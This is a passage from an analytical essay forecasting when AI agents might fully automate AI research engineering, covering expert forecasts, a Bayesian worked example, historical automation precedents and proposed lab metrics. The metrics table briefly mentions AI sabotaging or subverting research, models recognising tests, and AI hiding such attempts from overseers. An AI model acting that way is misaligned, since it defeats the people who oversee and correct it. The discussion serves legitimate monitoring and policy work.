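A tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If research tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, people can be ten times as fast only when agents have taken over at least 90 percent of the original work. Yet OpenAI's agents failed or needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, or extra work by agents may make up for other things that people have no time to do, but it seems at least as likely that AI has sped up progress by less than METR's central estimate implies. Thomas Kwa estimated a speedup of only about 2.5 times for the second quarter, based on the amount of code.

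For this reason, 2027 seems too early as a central estimate for the capability date, though the chance of it is too large to ignore. Cotra's argument also gives some support to an early date, because if researchers are ten times as fast, agents have already taken over most of the work and only a few tasks may remain.

### Later forecasts

METR's February model predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and METR presented it partly as a check on that more complicated model, whose details might fit past data without predicting anything. METR published the estimate before its staff had looked inside Anthropic, so the date would probably be earlier now. The model also forecasts only 99 percent automation, and people could remain in the role to do the last 1 percent.

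Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI, because its results are much easier to check than a choice of research direction.

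The researcher Ege Erdil expects automation to take longer. In a debate that Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts are consistent, because a median of 2040 puts half the probability on earlier dates. If "full automation" covers all human work, his median is also compatible with a much earlier date for research engineers.

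The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), an assessment by experts from many countries, gives three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030 rather than a single date: progress could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. It names AI that speeds up AI research as a possible cause of the acceleration.

The table sorts the forecasts by event.

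| Forecast | What would happen | Date | Closest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A lab would prefer AI alone to the best human researchers alone | 2027 | Capability |
| Todd | Anthropic's research is close to fully automated | End of 2027 | Capability, perhaps with supervisors |
| OpenAI | An automated researcher works under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) | Partial capability |
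| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | About 2028 | Capability |
| METR | AI does 99 percent of AI research and development | About 2032 | Nearly capability |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | Possibly wider than AI research |

None of them predicts when labs will stop employing research engineers.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on general forecasting questions. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress was measured in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better methods. The experts gave a median chance of 20 percent and the superforecasters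 8 percent.

The two groups' forecasts moved closer together, to 18 percent for the superforecasters and 20.5 percent for the experts, when METR asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. AI beating people at a set of day-long research tasks would not have changed either group's forecast much, since many forecasters already expected that by 2027.

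About fifteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. This doesn't settle the survey question because the two studies used different measures and different earlier periods. The survey's threshold is also threefold growth sustained for two years, which would have to begin by the start of 2027 to finish before 2029. If the pace were twice the survey's baseline at the start of 2027 and rose steadily, it would have to reach four times the baseline by the end of 2028 to average three. The superforecasters' 8 percent now looks low, but growth could still fall short of the threshold.

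Forecasters who follow AI full time have often changed their minds. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in November it judged that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. It is sensible to revise a forecast in response to evidence, but a median that moves by more than a year in a single quarter will probably move again, possibly in the other direction.

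### Combining history with recent measurements

Bayesian updating can combine a slow historical record with fast recent progress. The forecaster starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The probabilities in the following example are illustrative.

The three historical cases suggest a probability of about 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, that the capability date will fall before 2030. In those cases, the gap between a first machine and a good enough one lasted 28, about 35 and 58 years. If AI agents were a random fourth case, they would have a one in four chance of having the shortest gap, under 28 years. Spreading that chance evenly over the 28 years gives the first five, 2025 to 2029, a probability of about 4.5 percent, rounded up here to 5.

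The forecaster might then give a rise like the doubling of OpenAI's success rate a 60 percent chance if the claim is true and a 15 percent chance if it is false. The second figure is as high as 15 percent because agents could improve quickly at delegated tasks while the final tasks stayed out of reach. The rise is four times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17 percent.

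Better models would cause both the success rates and METR's finding about Anthropic, so a forecaster who already knows about the success rates should be less surprised by the finding. If the forecaster gives it a factor of 1.5, the odds are 6 to 19, or 24 percent. Another factor of four would raise the probability to 46 percent, but would count some of the same evidence twice. Much of the difference between confident and cautious forecasters could come from this kind of double counting.

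The forecast depends just as much on the starting probability. A forecaster who thinks telephone switches and looms have little to do with software might start at 20 percent, and the same evidence would then raise the probability to 60 percent. The historical prior is weak because it is based on three machines and a debatable start date, so 20 percent is at least as easy to defend as 5 percent.

The historical adoption lags affect the reliance date but not this calculation, because they begin only after the machine works. Suppose the forecaster who reached 24 percent gives a lab a 70 percent chance of relying on agents within a year of the capability date. The chance that it does so by the end of 2030 is then at least 17 percent. If such a lab has an even chance of cutting the role by 90 percent within two more years, the chance of that cut by the end of 2032 is at least 8 percent. Someone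 who expects labs to move as slowly as the New York Times, which took four years to retire its Linotypes after the printers had agreed to it, would use a much lower number than 70 percent but could keep the 24 percent.

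## What signals would come before full automation?

A lab close to full automation would probably let agents do even its hardest research without checks, and its output would stay about the same while its engineers were away. Labs publish very little about either. The figures they do publish, such as lines of code, spending on agents and staff estimates of productivity, can rise a lot without the role getting much closer to full automation.

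### What people could see before earlier roles ended

Telephone operators had the clearest warning, because the local company spent two to three years preparing to automate each exchange and hired temporary operators for the last few months. New York's compositors got job guarantees four years before the Times set its last issue on Linotype machines.

New equipment and new rules gave longer warning that a role might end, but did not indicate when. Automatic elevator doors arrived 15 years before most of New York's operators had gone, and United kept a third crew member on its 737s until 16 years after the FAA dropped its weight-based rule on crew size.

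There is little evidence for another plausible warning sign, that employers stop hiring beginners well before a role is automated. Telephone exchanges stopped hiring most beginners when they switched to automatic equipment, not years ahead. Langley was still hiring human computers in 1967, two decades after NACA acquired an electronic computer for it, so hiring gave them little or no warning. There is no good record of how much notice elevator operators in a particular building had. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed early, but mostly before power looms were common.

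In past automation, the most precise warnings came from slow physical preparation, which an AI lab mostly doesn't need. A lab may only have to change a permission setting to let agents start training runs by themselves. The warning could therefore be weeks, compared with two or three years at a telephone exchange.

A lab preparing for automation might hire contractors instead of permanent engineers, promise its engineers other jobs, or build research tools that people can't easily use. These signs could also mislead. In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and similar projects. The company said it did this for safety, but the move looks a little like preparation for automation.

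### Signals inside a lab

The thresholds for a strong signal in this table are rough judgements.

| Signal | Latest reading | Strong signal | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of junior engineers | No regular public count | A growing lab hires no beginners for a year | Outsiders, roughly, from adverts and LinkedIn |
| Human interventions per task | At least one in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks (six months to September 2026) | Fewer than one long task in 100 needs help | The lab |
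| Work accepted without review | No public rate | Nobody reads agents' changes to training code, and defects don't rise | The lab and any auditors |
| Success in the weakest task category | 25 percent unaided for OpenAI's inference and serving code | Above 95 percent in every category | The lab, though outsiders can run similar tests |
| Who allocates computing power | People still set OpenAI's priorities and decide what to scale | Managers approve agents' plans for months without changing them | Senior staff and any auditors |
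| Output when people are absent | No public reading | Little change over several months | The lab |

The weakest category matters more than the average. If agents became perfect at monitoring but no better at inference code, the average would rise and OpenAI would still need engineers for the code.

Outsiders can test some of the weak categories themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers got the main questions of two unpublished papers from the papers' authors, then gave agents thousands of dollars of credit to answer them. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but if the authors in a larger test were willing to publish most of the agents' work under their own names, that would be one of the few strong signals visible from outside.

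How often engineers have to intervene in an agent's work indicates how many agents one engineer can supervise. If an agent needs help once every 60 hours instead of once every six, the same engineer can supervise ten times as many. But engineers also intervene less if they stop noticing mistakes, and they may stop reviewing work because there is too much of it. A lab can tell whether agents need less help or engineers are missing mistakes only if it also tracks how many defects turn up later.

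The absence test has a good precedent in the 1974 stoppage at the Daily News, which showed that the paper could come out without its printers. A lab could compare a normal fortnight with one when a whole team is on holiday. A weekend would show little, because agents could spend it finishing work people set up on Friday. Even a fortnight would test only whether agents can run experiments without the team. If the team's main contribution is choosing a good direction, the effect of its absence might take months to appear.

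### Hiring

Data on young software developers are better than data on AI labs, but they cover a broader group of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up much better. The fall began before AI agents could do much useful work. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

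A similar fall in the hiring of beginners at a lab would be hard to interpret. The lab might stop hiring them because agents had replaced them, or because it could attract enough experienced people. OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern, so it would be useful to know whether it now hires fewer human interns. Total headcount is a worse signal, since employment can rise until the last bottleneck task is automated.

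### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for labs, governments and outside researchers to track. Some measure how much research AI does, and others measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

| | What to measure | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiments** | | |
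| 1 | AI's scores on research tasks | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
| 2 | AI alone against people alone and mixed teams | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| 3 | How often the lab catches an AI told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether AI would try it unprompted |
| 4 | Misaligned behaviour in tests | Models may recognise a test |
| 5 | The yearly fall in computing needed for a given performance | Doesn't identify the cause |
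| **Surveys** | | |
| 6 | Staff estimates of AI use and productivity | Subjective |
| 7 | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it |
| **Operations** | | |
| 8 | How researchers spend their time | Misses mental effort |
| 9 | Defects in AI's work, by level of review | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
| 10 | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | AI may hide them |
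| **Organisation** | | |
| 11 | Researchers' number, seniority and performance | Funding and the job market also affect headcount |
| 12 | How the lab divides its computing power | Market demand also shifts it |
| 13 | Computing's share of research spending | Larger training runs also raise it |
| 14 | What AI may do with and without approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The 13th metric shows why no single number is enough. Suppose a lab spends $900 million on computing and $100 million on researchers, so computing's share is 90 percent. That share would rise to 94.7 percent if agents let the lab halve its research payroll, but also if the lab doubled its computing budget and automated nothing. Knowing how much of the computing runs the lab's own agents would help distinguish the two cases.

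The metrics work better in combination. For example, Chan and colleagues would worry if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were increasing. Such a lab might be relying on agents before they were ready.

Most of these metrics would give poor early warning of full automation, as Chan and colleagues largely concede. Many measure automation that has already happened. If choosing the research direction were the only task left to people, automating it might barely change the metrics, even though it could speed up research dramatically. Scores on research tasks can give earlier warning, but good tests eventually stop being informative. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure".

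Labs have started to publish some of the relevant data. OpenAI's November report covers how its researchers divide their time, what they think of AI, and how agent use compares with labour costs.

### Code and spending

Lines of code and spending on agents probably attract so much attention because they are easy to count. But as Kwa (2026) warns, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code does not mean eight times as much research.

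Some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). This spending doesn't measure how much useful work the agents do, since ten agents that all fail to fix the same bug cost ten times as much as one. Emberson's finding that agent use at OpenAI has been doubling roughly monthly is therefore good evidence of adoption, but weak evidence that its engineers are becoming unnecessary.

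### METR's trial of software developers

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known warning against trusting people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

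The developers also tended to write more lines of code per task with AI. Anyone who judged the trial by code output and the developers' opinions would have concluded that AI was a great help.

The result is dated because it comes from February to June 2025, when AI time horizons were an hour or two. The participants also knew their code unusually well. METR began a larger trial that August, but it ran into trouble because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. According to a progress report (METR 2026), participants also held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

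METR thought the data from its follow-up were too compromised for a reliable result, according to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), which objects to reports that treated the follow-up as proof of an 18 percent gain. METR called the data only "very weak evidence" of how much more AI was helping by early 2026, in a passage quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

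However, the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if their estimates of how much it helps are unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

The developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they depend on it, or at least strongly prefer to have it. This is a limited signal of whole-role automation, which requires AI that can do the job without them.

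### Surveys of lab staff

Anthropic has used staff surveys to judge whether its models could automate research. For its February 2026 risk report, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the available tests were no longer hard enough for its models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

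METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters with so few people. Even if 15 randomly chosen employees all said that a model couldn't replace a researcher, as many as 18 percent of the whole staff could still disagree (at the 95 percent confidence level).

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. But METR agreed that the model posed very little risk, partly because METR's own tests had since found it incapable of research in key areas.

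A later survey raised a different problem. Anthropic reported in April that its Mythos model had made staff about four times as productive, without making clear what that meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several possible meanings:

- Staff would get as much done without AI if they did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast.
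- A company four times the size, without AI, would get as much done.
- The work that staff did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.

The last claim is by far the weakest. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make twenty charts in one day, and making them by hand would have taken four. If the researcher would have made only three of those charts without AI, because the rest weren't worth the effort, the real gain is far less than fourfold.

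Redwood Research guessed that the true figure in the first sense was about 1.55. If Redwood's author instead believed the gain was fourfold, their median forecast for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

Redwood also offers a formula for turning faster staff into faster progress. If people work L times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, methods improve L^0.55 times as fast. Methods supply about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs supply the rest, so the overall pace is

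⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

With L = 1.55, AI progress is about 1.2 times as fast, and with L = 4 it is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an L of about 5.3. Anthropic had claimed that a doubling would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or an L of about 40.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic makes Redwood's guess look low, at least for the autumn. It implies that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which requires an L of about 3.7 in Redwood's formula, close to the survey's fourfold figure. The survey may still have been wrong in April, because the models had improved by October and METR's estimate is very uncertain. But a badly explained survey can still be roughly correct, so sceptics who dismissed this one could have missed a real signal.

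Redwood suggests that labs publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and ideally have a third party run the survey. It would prefer to survey employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings rather than a random sample. That could make the answers more precise, but people interested in AI forecasting may be unusually likely to expect fast progress.

### Could a lab keep the signals secret?

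A lab could hide most of these signals, because success rates, human interventions and review practices are all internal. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A company that wants investors might exaggerate it.

Public models can also give a false picture, since Anthropic's unreleased models make its recent acceleration much clearer, as Mowshowitz points out.

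METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was possible only because Anthropic agreed to it, shows how far access can help. The assessment was heavily redacted, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The public therefore learned that research had probably sped up, but did not learn enough to judge when it might no longer need people.

Official reports arrive late for a field moving this fast. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report covered events only up to 15 July. METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on 5 November. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have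 doubled between those two dates.

A yes-or-no threshold gives even less warning, because "not reached" could describe a model that is far from the threshold or one that is about to cross it. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30 percent.

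Outsiders can still partly estimate how much work each contributor does. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate the hours of work behind each of about 7,500 proposed code changes, then divided those hours among the contributors. This is better than counting lines of code, but it covers only code that outsiders can see and can't measure how much of the work still needs a person.

More disclosure would probably require new laws. California already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the descriptions needn't include any of the numbers in the tables above. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a single lab far ahead of the others. OpenAI wants the law to make companies publicly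 track their progress towards self-improving AI. Mowshowitz supports a blunter proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.
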